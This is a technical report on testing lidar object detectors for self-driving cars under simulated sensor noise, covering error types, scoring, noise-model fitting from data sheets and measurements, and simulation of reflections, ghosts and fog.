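# Testing self-driving lidar perception under sensor noise, and the limits of such tests as safety evidence

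## How lidar measures a scene and how a network recognises objects in it

Lidar (light detection and ranging) sensors measure distance by timing reflected laser light. Many self-driving vehicles carry lidar alongside cameras and radar, and use neural networks to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the lidar measurements. Every lidar makes errors. Distances come out slightly wrong, some laser pulses never come back, and the sensor sometimes records a point in empty air. An engineer can imitate these errors in software, add them to recorded scans at increasing strength, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. This report asks how fast recognition fails as the measurements get worse, and what such a test can prove about a vehicle.

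Researchers usually run such tests because conditions on the road differ from those in recordings. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, point out that the conditions a detector meets in use usually differ greatly from those in its training data, which can sharply reduce its accuracy. They want evaluations to report robustness as well as accuracy and speed.

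### Timing a pulse of light

Most automotive lidars emit a laser pulse a few nanoseconds long and time its echo. The light travels out and back, so the range is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two:

r = c × Δt / 2

A lidar pulse reflected from a car 50 m away returns after about 334 nanoseconds. A timing error of 1 nanosecond puts the range off by about 15 cm, half the distance light travels in that time. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller give an accuracy of 2 cm for the lidar they used to record KITTI, a well-known driving dataset. That accuracy requires timing good to about 0.13 nanoseconds.

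One pulse measures one direction, so the sensor has to scan. A spinning lidar rotates a stack of lasers, set at fixed vertical angles, through a full circle, while other designs steer the beam with tiny mirrors. Flash lidars light the entire scene at once. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) reports that they usually reach less than 100 m, because eye-safety rules cap the power and a flash spreads it across the whole scene. Each reflection the sensor detects becomes a return, which is a point with a position and usually an intensity. Intensity is the strength of the echo and depends partly on how reflective the surface is. The points from one scan make up a point cloud.

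Distant objects get few points, mainly because the lidar's beams spread apart with distance. The KITTI lidar has 64 beams over a vertical field of 26.8 degrees, turns ten times a second and collects about 1.3 million points a second. Each beam therefore takes a point every 0.18 degrees around the circle, and the beams are 0.43 degrees apart vertically if they are evenly spaced. At that spacing, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high would get roughly 1,200 points at 10 m, 47 at 50 m and 12 at 100 m. Removing half of the points would leave about 600 on the car at 10 m but only six on the car at 100 m.

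Real point counts also depend on the sensor and the object. For another driving dataset, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports at most 12,000 points on an object 3 m away and up to 100 on one at 80 m. Thin objects return fewer points. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), which used a 128-beam roadside lidar, found about as many points on a bicycle at 20 m as on a car at 40 m. The vertical spacing of the beams also changes how the count falls with distance, as *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) showed by comparing simulated layouts with a real sensor.

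The power of the echo that reaches the sensor also falls with the square of the distance, and shiny surfaces can reflect the light away from it. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) describes a car without a front licence plate that gave a single lidar point from its front between 30 and 50 m. The same lidar detected a stop sign, whose surface reflects light straight back to its source, at 114 m.

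### The families of error

A typical lidar registers an echo when the signal from its light sensor crosses a threshold. Sunlight makes that signal fluctuate, so the manufacturer's choice of threshold partly determines how many real points the lidar misses and how many false ones it reports. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, sets the threshold at five times the standard deviation of the background, and defines the maximum range as the distance at which the lidar still detects half of its pulses. Lowering the threshold to four standard deviations would increase the range by about 12% in clear air. But with the 400 comparisons per pulse in Guo's example, the formula gives a false-trigger chance of about 1 in 9,000 at the higher threshold and 1 in 80 at the lower one.

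Three kinds of error move a point that belongs to a real object.

- *Range noise* is error in the measured distance of a real return. It scatters from pulse to pulse around some central value.
- A *constant bias* pushes every range the same way, so averaging many pulses does not remove it. "Constant" is often a simplification: *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* (2018) models a bias that changes with distance and with the angle at which the beam meets the surface.
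- *Angular error* means that the beam pointed somewhere slightly different from the direction on record. An error of 0.1 degrees displaces a point by 9 cm at 50 m. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Camera, LiDAR, and IMU Spatiotemporal Calibration*, trace it to manufacturing and assembly tolerances, which the maker normally corrects before shipping.

The others change which points exist.

- A *missing return* is a pulse that hit something but produced no recorded point, perhaps because the surface was dark, mirror-like or too far away.
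- A *spurious return* is a recorded point where there is no solid object. Dust, fog and rain produce them, and so does a false trigger from sunlight.
- *Interference* occurs when a lidar picks up another lidar's pulse, either directly or after it has scattered off something, the two routes that *A Probabilistic Approach to Estimating Allowed SNR Values for Automotive LiDARs* distinguishes. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark of corrupted lidar data, describes the result as noisy points in the middle distance between the sensors.

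Dirt or ice on a lidar sensor's cover can both hide real objects and create false ones, as Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020) note in their survey of lidar faults, *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*. A beam that clips the corner of a building may strike two surfaces and return two echoes, which leaves the range ambiguous. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026) studies that case and calls the shape of lidar's error distributions an open research problem. So anyone who simulates lidar noise is making an assumption about that shape, even if they have the sensor's data sheet.

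### From points to boxes

A classifier labels a single object already separated from the rest of the scene. A detector must also find the objects. It takes the whole point cloud and outputs 3D boxes, each with a position, size, heading, label such as "pedestrian" and confidence score. Some detectors do this in one pass, while others first propose regions that probably contain an object and then refine them. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) groups detectors by this difference.

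Before the network can recognise objects, it has to organise the points, which arrive as a list and are dense near the sensor but sparse far away. There are four common ways to do this, and noise affects each one differently.

Point networks compute features from the raw coordinates of each point and its neighbours. A small displacement changes those features slightly. Missing returns probably do more harm, at least on distant objects, where each point already has few neighbours.

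Voxel networks divide space into small 3D cells, summarise the points in each cell, and run 3D convolutions (filters that slide over the grid) to detect larger shapes. Smaller cells preserve more detail, but a small position error is more likely to move a point into a different cell. With 10 cm cells, a 2 cm shift along one axis does this about one time in five.

Pillar networks use vertical columns instead of cells. This flattens the scene into an image from above, which a fast 2D network can process. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, trained PointPillars, the best-known design, with columns 33 cm wide. The same 2 cm shift moves a point across a column border about one time in sixteen, and a shift in height never does. Pillar networks are probably more vulnerable to added points, since many keep only the largest value of each feature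 in a column, and one stray point can supply that value.

Range-image networks process the scan as an image in the sensor's own layout, with one row per beam and one column per horizontal direction. Li and Ibanez-Guzman show a 32-beam scan stored as 32 by 1,800 pixels. Range noise changes a pixel's value but not its position, and a missing return leaves a pixel empty. If the sensor keeps only one echo per pulse, a spurious return in front of a car overwrites the car's pixel. Many of these networks label individual points; those that detect objects go on to predict boxes from the pixels.

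These are expectations based on the designs, and experiments support only some of them. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two voxel detectors with two pillar detectors on nuScenes. Shifting points reduced accuracy on cars by 66% and 39% for the voxel detectors, and by 20% and 10% for the pillar detectors. Adding points affected the pillar detectors more, reducing their accuracy by 32% and 85%, compared with 4% and 8% for the voxel detectors. Dropping points reduced the accuracy of all four by between 15% and 26%.

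This is decent evidence that the designs fail differently, but it doesn't show much about how they handle ordinary sensor noise. An algorithm designed the changes to make detectors fail, and the researchers chose attacks so that every detector faced at least one suited to its weaknesses. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari tested six detectors and found them robust when random points moved in random directions, but not when the changes were planned.

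### Scoring a detector

Average precision, or AP, is the usual score. It rests on two fractions: precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Take a scene with four cars and a detector that outputs five boxes. Rank the boxes by confidence and work down the list:

| Confidence | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
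| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each level of recall is the highest achieved at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because the detector never found the fourth car. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 100. mAP is the mean of the AP values for all classes.

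AP falls to 50 if noise hides the car that scored 0.70, and to 48 if noise creates a phantom car with a confidence of 0.97. These scores are almost the same, but missing a car might cause the vehicle to hit something, while detecting a phantom might make it brake for nothing. AP alone does not distinguish these failures, so a noise test also needs counts of missed and false objects.

Whether a detection counts as "right" in the table also depends on the chosen rule. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total volume the two cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. KITTI's image benchmark, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. Sun and colleagues apply the same thresholds of 0.7 and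 0.5 to 3D boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. For a vehicle 4.73 m long and 2.08 m wide, the typical size in their detector, a box of the correct size and heading can be off by 83 cm lengthways or 37 cm sideways before it counts as wrong, while the limit for a pedestrian's box is about 29 cm.

Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU for nuScenes because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the true one. They instead match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, and average AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A detector whose boxes shift by 40 cm under noise would keep most of its nuScenes score but could lose a lot under IoU, so a ten-point drop on one benchmark is not comparable with a ten-point drop on another.

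Three public datasets supply most of the scans for this kind of test:

- KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, has 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds in its 3D benchmark, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*.
- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with one 32-beam lidar and including rain and night driving.
- The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with five lidars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, and about 12 million 3D boxes.

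Even without added noise, scores on these data fall steeply with distance. On the easier of two difficulty levels, Sun and colleagues' PointPillars detector reached an AP of 82 for vehicles within 30 m, 59 between 30 and 50 m, and 36 beyond 50 m. Their scoring also ignores any labelled object that has no lidar points. This is reasonable for clean scans, but if a test simulates missing returns and the software then recounts the points, a car that has lost all its points no longer counts as a miss. To count such misses, the test has to take its list of objects from the clean scan.

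### Two meanings of "certify"

Researchers who work on neural networks and officials who regulate vehicles both speak of certifying a system, and they mean different things by it.

The researchers define a certificate as a mathematical guarantee that an output stays correct for every input in a defined set, which they call the perturbation set. For example, a proof might show that a classifier will still label a particular point cloud "car" if each of its points moves up to 2 cm in any direction. The proof covers every such displacement, including untested ones, but not a displacement of 3 cm, a missing return (unless the set includes deletions) or another car's point cloud.

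A regulator's approval is a legal decision that a manufacturer may sell a vehicle or run it on public roads. It covers the whole vehicle within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. The evidence includes tests, documents and engineering judgement, and no mathematical proof settles the decision. Safety standards provide part of the framework. Goelles and colleagues assign a broken component inside a lidar to ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. Dirt, bad weather and interference fall under ISO PAS 21448, which covers systems that perform inadequately without such a fault. Most of the errors that a noise test simulates are of this second kind, in which the lidar works as its maker intended but the measurement is still wrong.

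## Choosing a noise model for a sensor

A noise model is a rule for altering the points of a recorded scan to imitate the errors of a particular sensor. Heiden, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *Physics-based Simulation of Continuous-Wave LIDAR for Localization, Calibration and Tracking* that general-purpose robot simulators typically add zero-mean Gaussian noise to each distance, which leaves a significant gap between simulation and reality. A tester who has the sensor can build a better model by reading its data sheet, measuring flat targets at several ranges, angles and reflectivities, fitting a distribution to the errors, and checking for errors that the distribution doesn't explain.

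### Reading the data sheet

Data sheets list accuracy and precision separately. Accuracy is how far the average reading lies from the true distance, and precision is how widely single readings scatter around their average. The lidar maker Ouster calculates accuracy from the mean of 100 measurements of a static target, and gives precision as one standard deviation. If a lidar's readings of a wall exactly 50 m away average 50.03 m with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the lidar has a bias of 3 cm and range noise of 4 cm. A simulation should add the same bias to every reading and draw the noise afresh each time.

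For the OS2, a long-range lidar, Ouster (2020) gives an accuracy of ±3 cm on matte surfaces and ±10 cm on retroreflectors such as road signs. On a matte target that reflects 10% of the light, the precision is ±2.5 cm up to 30 m, ±4 cm from 30 to 60 m, and ±8 cm beyond 60 m, so one fixed figure won't describe this sensor. A straight line fitted to the three precision values, using 15, 45 and 90 m to represent the bands, gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 cm plus 0.075 cm per metre of range.

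The ±3 cm figure is a tolerance, so it doesn't give the bias of any one unit, and the precision bands apply to one kind of surface. Hesai's *Distance accuracy and precision* lists causes of scatter that include the target's reflectivity and roughness, noise in the lidar's components and instability in its pulses. A maker can measure the sensor's own noise in a laboratory, but the scatter caused by the target depends on the scene.

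Nearby objects may also affect a lidar's noise. *Toward open benchmark tests for automotive lidars, year 1* (2023) reports a field test of eight automotive lidars on child-sized targets of 10% reflectivity. The readings spread by 3.6 cm on average, close to the 3 cm that makers typically advertise. When the researchers put retroreflective signs, cones and barricades beside the targets, the spread rose to 4.6 cm and the lidars recorded 24% fewer points on the targets. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the position of the sun. Still, a lidar may well measure a child next to a road sign worse than its data sheet indicates.

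### Measuring flat targets

A flat board makes a good target because the tester knows its true shape, so any scatter around the plane is error. Song and Harmening (2025), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Angular, Range, and Reflectance Influences on Laser scanners*, mounted 30 cm panels on a laboratory rail, 5, 10 and 15 m from an automotive lidar, the Robosense Airy. The panels reflected 1.4%, 10% or 95% of the light. At 5 m, Song and Harmening also turned the panels to incidence angles of 30 and 60 degrees, where 0 means the beam hits the surface head-on. For each placement they fitted a plane to the points and took the standard deviation of the points' distances from it.

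The standard deviation of the Airy's measurements ranged from 8 to 33 mm. It was about 32 mm on the white panel at only 5 m, although dark, distant and tilted surfaces would be expected to produce the most noise. The strong echo from the white panel may have saturated the light sensor. Precision was best at about 10 m. At 15 m the black panel produced no points, and only one line of points crossed each of the other panels, too few to fit a plane reliably.

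The scatter at 5 m also fell as the panels turned away from the lidar, but geometry may explain part of the drop. The scatter is measured perpendicular to the fitted plane, whereas a range error moves a point along the beam. At an incidence angle of 60 degrees, a 2 cm range error moves the point only 1 cm off the plane. Constant range noise would therefore look half as large at 60 degrees as at 0. Dividing the scatter by the cosine of the incidence angle corrects for this before measurements at different angles are compared.

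A plane fit can't reveal bias either, because the fitted plane always passes through the centre of the points, so their distances from it average zero even if every range is 10 cm too long. To find the bias, the tester needs an independent measurement of the distance. *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* used an interferometer, an optical instrument accurate here to about a thousandth of a millimetre. The researchers powered each lidar for at least an hour before measuring, kept the room at 20 °C, and recorded 45 seconds of data at each of 96 combinations of distance and angle. They went no farther than 10 m because the beam no longer fit on their 60 cm board at steep angles.

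Bias changed little at small incidence angles and then grew quickly at larger ones, passing 20 cm on one of the three lidars. It always made the board seem closer, because light from the near side of the tilted laser spot arrives first. Large incidence angles are common on the road. Beams from a lidar 1.7 m above flat ground meet the road at an incidence angle of 80 degrees at a range of 10 m.

### Fitting a distribution

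Two sensors with the same standard deviation can make very different errors. The table compares four noise models, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm, applied independently to every point in a 100,000-point scan.

| Model | Error in each range | Points wrong by over 6 cm | Points wrong by over 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any value within ±3.5 cm, all equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | A bell curve around zero | about 270 | 0 |
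| Laplacian | A sharper peak with longer tails | about 1,440 | about 85 |
| Impulse | 1% of points jump 20 cm nearer or farther; the rest are exact | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Gaussian noise suits errors that add up from many small, independent causes, such as fluctuations in the lidar's electronics. Uniform noise suits rounding errors, or errors for which the tester knows only a limit. Laplacian noise produces more large errors than Gaussian noise, and impulse noise simulates false triggers and other isolated failures.

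"2 cm of noise" can mean that errors are uniformly distributed up to 2 cm in either direction, which gives a standard deviation of only 1.2 cm, or that they are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm, in which case about a third of them exceed 2 cm.

Modelling a real lidar's noise probably requires a mixture of distributions. In *Toward open benchmark tests for automotive lidars, year 1*, the readings often clustered near the centre but had heavy tails. Outliers were usually 1% to 3% of readings, but as many as 14% for some lidars and targets. A Gaussian with a small share of impulses is therefore a sensible starting point, since a Gaussian alone will tend to understate the large errors. Detecting these rare errors takes a lot of data. A hundred readings are enough to estimate a Gaussian's standard deviation to within about 7%, but will probably include no instance of a failure that occurs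 in one reading in a thousand.

One can check the fit by subtracting the predicted bias from each measured error and dividing by the predicted standard deviation. If the Gaussian model is right, these residuals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and about 3 in 1,000 lie beyond ±3. If they show a slope when plotted against range, angle or reflectivity, the model lacks a term. These checks are best done on target positions left out of the fit, because a flexible formula can match the data it was fitted to and still fail elsewhere. Ignoring a bias also inflates the noise estimate. If readings have a 2 cm bias and noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a zero-mean Gaussian fit gives a standard deviation of 2.8 cm.

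### Putting the noise along the laser ray

Many tests add separate noise to each point's x, y and z coordinates. This is easy to program, but a lidar doesn't measure x, y and z. It measures a range r along a beam whose direction it already has, and software calculates the position from the two. If u is an arrow of length one in the beam's direction, the point lies at r × u, and a range error e moves it to

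p′ = (r + e) × u

Range error moves a point only along the beam. Angular error moves it sideways, but usually much less at short range. Ouster specifies an angular accuracy of ±0.01 degrees for the OS2, which is a sideways error of 0.09 cm at 5 m and 0.9 cm at 50 m. Adding 2 cm of noise to every axis implies an angular error of 0.23 degrees at 5 m, 23 times the specified figure.

The choice of noise model matters most where a beam grazes a surface. Suppose a lidar 1.7 m above a flat road measures a point on the road at a range of 50 m. A 2 cm range error raises or lowers the point by only 0.07 cm, but a 2 cm error on the z axis moves it by 2 cm. Equal noise on all three axes would make that stretch of road look about 30 times rougher than range noise does, so the detector would be tested on a kind of error that its sensor doesn't produce.

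*Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (Ongan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the better method from robotics. The researchers trained a humanoid robot in simulation to swing along monkey bars using lidar. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm to the measured distance, and varied each ray's direction within the beam's 0.625-degree cone. On the real sensor, the main distortion appeared at edges, where one beam hits both a bar and the background. In simulation, they therefore deleted 5% of edge points and moved another 20% along the ray towards the background. The real robot completed the full sequence in 14 of 15 trials. The noise model was evidently good enough for this task, but the researchers compared network designs and not noise models, so it's unclear how much it helped.

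### The ModelNet40-E formula

Alonso, Li and Li (2025), in *ModelNet40-E*, published a formula that includes range, angle, bias and outliers. They used it to add noise to ModelNet40, a standard set of 12,311 point clouds made from computer-aided design (CAD) models of objects in 40 categories. For each point, the formula takes the range r from a virtual sensor and the incidence angle θ:

σ_range = a + b × r

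σ_angle = 1 + c × (1 − cos θ)

μ = k × (1 − cos θ)

The range error is Gaussian with mean μ (the bias) and standard deviation σ. Alonso and colleagues don't write out how σ_range and σ_angle combine into σ. Because σ_angle has no unit and equals 1 for a surface that faces the sensor, it presumably multiplies σ_range, giving σ = σ_range × σ_angle. An outlier probability sets the share of points that are replaced with random points in a box around the object.

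| Setting | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (base noise) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| b (growth with range) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| c (effect of angle on noise) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| k (bias) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Share of outliers | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Take the moderate level, a range of 2.0 and an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5:

- σ_range = 0.005 + 0.002 × 2.0 = 0.009
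- σ_angle = 1 + 2.0 × 0.5 = 2
- σ = 0.009 × 2 = 0.018
- μ = 0.010 × 0.5 = 0.005

The measured range is then 2.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018, and 2% of the points are outliers.

Alonso and colleagues label a in metres, but their objects are normalised CAD models, all scaled to a common size, so 0.018 doesn't mean 1.8 cm on a road. If each object fills a sphere of radius 1, 0.018 is 0.9% of its size, or about 4 cm on a car 4.7 m long and 0.9 cm on a chair 1 m high. Using the moderate values as metres in a road scene would give a standard deviation of 20.5 cm on a surface facing the sensor at 100 m, compared with 8 cm on the OS2 data sheet.

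Some of the formula's assumptions are also doubtful. It adds the bias to the range, which makes tilted surfaces appear farther from the sensor, whereas in the interferometer experiment they always appeared closer. The formula's bias reaches half its maximum by 60 degrees, while the measured bias rose sharply only at steeper angles. Alonso and colleagues say that "empirical studies" inspired their simulation, but the work they cite, *BlenSor* by Gschwandtner, Kwitt and colleagues (2011), introduces a toolbox for simulating sensors. The formula is best used as a template, with coefficients from the tester's own measurements.

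### Independent and shared errors

If 100 points on the back of a car have independent range errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm, the errors largely cancel, and the average range has a standard deviation of 2 / √100 = 0.2 cm. If every range is instead 2 cm too long, the average is also 2 cm too long, however many points there are.

Real errors often fall somewhere between these cases. If n errors have the same standard deviation σ, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

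σ × √((1 − ρ) / n + ρ)

Averaging 100 points with 2 cm errors and a correlation of 0.1 between them gives a standard error of 0.66 cm, more than three times the 0.2 cm for independent errors. Adding more points would not bring it below 0.63 cm.

Independent noise and shared errors probably harm a detector differently. Independent noise blurs the surface of a car, which may make it harder to recognise, while a shared error moves the whole car without changing its shape. A 2 cm shift would hardly affect the detector's score, because a box can be 37 cm off to the side and still count as correct. Shared errors do more damage when software combines many scans. In *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling*, a robot's map of a straight tunnel was bent, and the direction of the bend depended on which wall the robot had followed. The bend was repeatable, so independent noise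 could not explain it.

To check flat-target data for a shared error, one can average the residuals of neighbouring points in groups of 4, then 16, then 64. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the averages halves at each step. If it levels off, the points share part of their error, and the simulation should draw one error for each scan (or for each laser) as well as one for each point.

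### How SORBET derived its noise from manuals

Testers without a laboratory have to work from documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) used lidar manuals and earlier studies to design four kinds of small change to KITTI scans. Their framework, SORBET, applies these changes and measures how a detector's output differs.

SORBET's range errors shift selected points by at most 2 cm. This limit is below the 3 cm and 5 cm accuracies in the two cited manuals, but it matches the figure given for the KITTI and nuScenes recordings. SORBET applies the shifts to the whole scan, to labelled objects only, or to an object's points in one common direction, which imitates a calibration fault. The shifts follow the x, y and z axes, not the laser ray. SORBET offers uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian versions. According to the description, these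 distributions select which points move, but it is unclear how they set the size of each shift.

SORBET seems to simulate false positives the wrong way round. The OS2 data sheet gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, where a false positive is a spurious return. SORBET instead removes one point in 10,000, which simulates a missing return. At the data sheet's rate, a scan of 100,000 points would have about ten spurious returns.

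The researchers had to guess the size of the other two changes. They could find no figures for how many points an object gains or loses with its colour and material, so they relied on one earlier study and removed 60% of an object's points to imitate a change from white to black, or added 67% to imitate a more reflective surface. They also found no experiments that measured how range error grows with distance on complex surfaces, so they applied the OS2's precision bands to scans from a different lidar, a Velodyne HDL-64E.

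Researchers often lack the data to model a sensor error physically. In *ISETAuto*, Liu, Farrell and Wandell (2021) deleted a random 20% of their simulated lidar points because they lacked such data for signal loss. Guesses like this can show whether a detector is sensitive to a kind of error, but not how often that error occurs on the road.

SORBET also adds its noise to real scans, which already contain some. The squares of independent noise levels add, so adding 2 cm of noise to a scan that already has 2 cm gives a total of 2.8 cm. To simulate a sensor with 4 cm of noise from the same scan, the tester would need to add about 3.5 cm.

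### What another tester needs to know

The name of the sensor isn't enough to reproduce a noise model. One version of Ouster's *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar* data sheet gives a precision of ±0.5 to ±10, presumably in centimetres. In another version, Ouster gives ±0.5 to ±3 cm and calls the figures typical. The record should therefore include the revision of the data sheet, along with every choice that affects where a point ends up. For a simple model of the OS2, it might look like this:

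| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the figures | OS2 data sheet, v2.0 Rev C; matte target, 10% reflectivity |
| Range noise | Gaussian; standard deviation of 1.1 cm plus 0.075 cm per metre of range; no cut-off |
| Direction | Along the ray from the sensor's centre; no angular error |
| Shared error | One bias per scan, uniform within ±3 cm |
| Outliers | One point in 10,000 moves along its ray to a random range between 1 and 100 m |
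| Angle and reflectivity | No effect included, for lack of measurements |
| Original scans | 3,769 KITTI scans, with their recorded noise left in |
| Other values | Intensity unchanged |
| Software | Code version, random seed and order of the steps |

If the figures come from measurements, the record should also include the targets' sizes and reflectivities, the ranges and angles, the number of readings, the warm-up time and the temperature. Publishing a few altered scans also lets other testers check their code against them point by point.

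## Simulating reflections, weather and missing returns

Range noise moves recorded points, but reflections, weather and dark surfaces also add or remove points. To imitate those effects, a simulator has to calculate how much light returns from each pulse and whether the sensor would detect it.

### From a ray to a return

A typical simulator repeats five steps for every pulse:

1. Cast a ray from the sensor's position at the moment of firing, in the direction of the beam.
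2. Find the first surface that the ray meets. Note its range R, its reflectivity ρ (the share of light it reflects) and the incidence angle θ.
3. Compute the power of the echo.
4. Compare that power with the detection threshold. If the echo is too weak, record nothing, which gives a missing return.
5. Otherwise, add range error along the ray and record the point with its intensity.

The lidar equation supplies the power in step 3. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, use this form for a surface wider than the beam:

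P = C × ρ × cos θ / R²

C combines the laser's power with the properties of the optics. In fog, the right-hand side also needs a factor of exp(−2αR), where α describes how quickly the air weakens the light. The exponent includes a 2 because the light travels out and back.

Suppose a lidar can only just detect a surface that reflects 10% of the light and faces the sensor at 100 m. The equation then gives the limit for other surfaces:

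| Surface | Farthest detectable distance |
|---|---|
| Reflects 80%, faces the lidar | 283 m |
| Reflects 10%, faces the lidar | 100 m |
| Reflects 10%, incidence angle of 60 degrees | 71 m |
| Reflects 2%, faces the lidar | 45 m |
| Flat road that reflects 10%, 1.7 m below the lidar | 26 m |

The road disappears first because cos θ shrinks with distance, so its echo weakens with the cube of the range. The echo from an object small enough to fit entirely inside the beam, such as a pebble, weakens with the fourth power of the range, so doubling the distance makes it 16 times weaker. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the equation with R⁴ in the denominator, which applies directly to such an object.

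Simulators often simplify step 3. CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, calculates intensity as exp(−a × d), where d is the distance and a describes the air, according to *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics* (Ali, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Under that formula, a black car and a white car at the same distance return the same intensity.

### Wide beams, glass and mirrors

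Modeling a laser beam as a single ray is also a simplification, because the beam widens as it travels. With the divergence of 0.003 radians that Hahner and colleagues use, the beam is about 15 cm wide at 50 m. At the edge of a car, part of the beam hits the car and the rest continues to whatever is behind it.

If the two surfaces are far apart, the sensor receives two separate echoes. Depending on its settings, it reports the strongest, the last or both, and the simulator has to follow the same rule. If the surfaces are close together, the echoes overlap. With the pulse shape in the snowfall paper, which is 10 nanoseconds wide at half power, two equally strong echoes from surfaces less than 1.5 m apart merge into one peak halfway between them. If a pedestrian stood 1 m in front of a wall, a lidar that times the peak would record some points in the empty space half a metre behind the pedestrian.

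A simulator that casts one ray per pulse can't produce these mixed edge points. It would have to cast a bundle of rays across the width of the beam, add up their echoes and look for peaks in the total. Tracing nine rays per pulse, for example, takes roughly nine times as long as tracing one.

Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *LiDARsim* that at most angles, lidar pulses pass through car windows and produce no detectable return. Ali and colleagues compared real and simulated scans of a research park, using a simulator that treated glass as solid. The simulated scans lacked the points that the real scans contained behind the glass, apparently inside the building.

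A polished surface can create a ghost object. Suppose a beam travels 10 m to the shiny side of a truck, bounces off, and hits a car 6 m farther on. The light returns by the same route. The lidar measures a distance of 16 m and records a point that far away in the direction it fired the beam, which is 6 m beyond the side of the truck. If enough pulses do this, the detector may report a car there.

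To simulate a ghost, the program has to continue the ray after the first surface. If u is the direction of the beam and n is an arrow of length one perpendicular to the surface, the reflected direction is

u′ = u − 2(u · n)n

The program traces u′ to the next surface, adds the two distances, and places the point at that total range along the original direction u. The light bounces off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, so if the truck's side reflects 10% of the light like a mirror, the ghost's echo has 1% of the strength of a direct echo from the same object at 16 m. Retroreflective road signs return more light to the sensor than matte objects do, so their ghosts are more likely to pass the detection threshold.

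Manivasagam and colleagues measured how much such effects change a detector's output. They rebuilt twenty 20-second highway recordings in simulation and ran the same detector on the real and simulated scans. To score the agreement, they treated the detections on the real scans as correct and computed AP for the detections on the simulated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their basic simulator, with one ray per pulse and no further bounces, scored 0.77. Adding the real sensor's multiple echoes raised the score to 0.81, although the echoes made up only about 5% of the points. In one scene, the detector failed on the simulated scan because the echoes were missing, and the planning software then chose an unsafe path.

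### Fog

Fog weakens the echo from a solid object and also sends back an echo of its own. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculate both and keep the stronger one. *Robo3D* uses their method. For a point with intensity i at range R in a clear scan, the two echoes are

i_hard = i × exp(−2αR)

i_soft = i × R² × (β / β₀) × I

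The first is the echo of the solid object, and the second is the peak echo of the fog. The coefficient β describes how much light the fog scatters back, and β₀ describes how reflective the object is. I is the height of the fog's peak echo for a pulse of standard strength. It has no simple formula because every metre of fog contributes to it, so the program adds up the contributions numerically.

If i_soft is larger than i_hard, the program moves the point to the distance of the fog's peak. Otherwise it leaves the point where it was and reduces its intensity to i_hard.

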